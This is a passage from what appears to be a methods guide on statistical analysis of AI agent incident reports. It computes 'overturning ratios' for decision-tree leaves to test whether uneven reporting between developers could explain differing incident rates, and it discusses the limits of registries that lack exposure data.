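An analyst can put the same calculation beside each leaf by dividing its reported rate by the rate in all other runs. This *overturning ratio* is the difference in reporting that would fully explain why the leaf stands out. For the pruned tree in the two-developer example, where A reports 80% of incidents and B 10%, the results are:

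| Leaf | Reports | Runs | Reports per 1,000 runs | Overturning ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, open, no approval | 64 | 10,000 | 6.4 | 13.7 |
| A, open, approval | 16 | 20,000 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| A, closed | 56 | 70,000 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| B, all runs | 17 | 100,000 | 0.17 | 1/8 |

The first leaf would be no worse than the rest only if its reporting were 13.7 times as complete as theirs. It is about 2.3 times as complete, and the leaf's true rate is 5.8 times that of other runs. B's leaf would be no safer than the rest if its reporting were one-eighth as complete, which it is. An analyst who doesn't know how complete the reporting is can still judge whether such differences are plausible. A developer that reads its logs could easily report eight times the share of incidents that a developer waiting for complaints would, so B's low rate is poor evidence of safety.

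For A's first leaf, the comparison with A's other runs is more useful because it removes the difference between developers. The overturning ratio for this comparison is 8. If A reports more than 12.5% of incidents in its other runs, reporting can't be eight times as complete in the leaf, so lost reports alone can't explain the result.

To allow for chance, the analyst should also show the end of the ratio's confidence interval that is closest to 1, which is about 9.9 for the first leaf compared with all other runs. The analyst should compute the ratio, like the leaf's rate, from data not used to grow the tree.

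These marks can weaken a finding, but they can't reveal a region that underreporting has hidden. In the earlier example where low reporting hid the dangerous set-up at both developers, the tree made no splits, so there was no leaf to mark. Any set-up with an ordinary reported rate might have eight times the incidents if its reporting were one-eighth as complete, but that applies equally to every set-up, so it doesn't help an analyst decide where to look.

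If nobody in a set-up reports incidents, the absence of reports is compatible with any incident rate. A database without exposure data won't list such a set-up. Kumar and colleagues note that the Agent Incident Registry doesn't record the language of its sources, the country of an incident or where the system was deployed. Its users therefore can't tell which countries or languages are missing.
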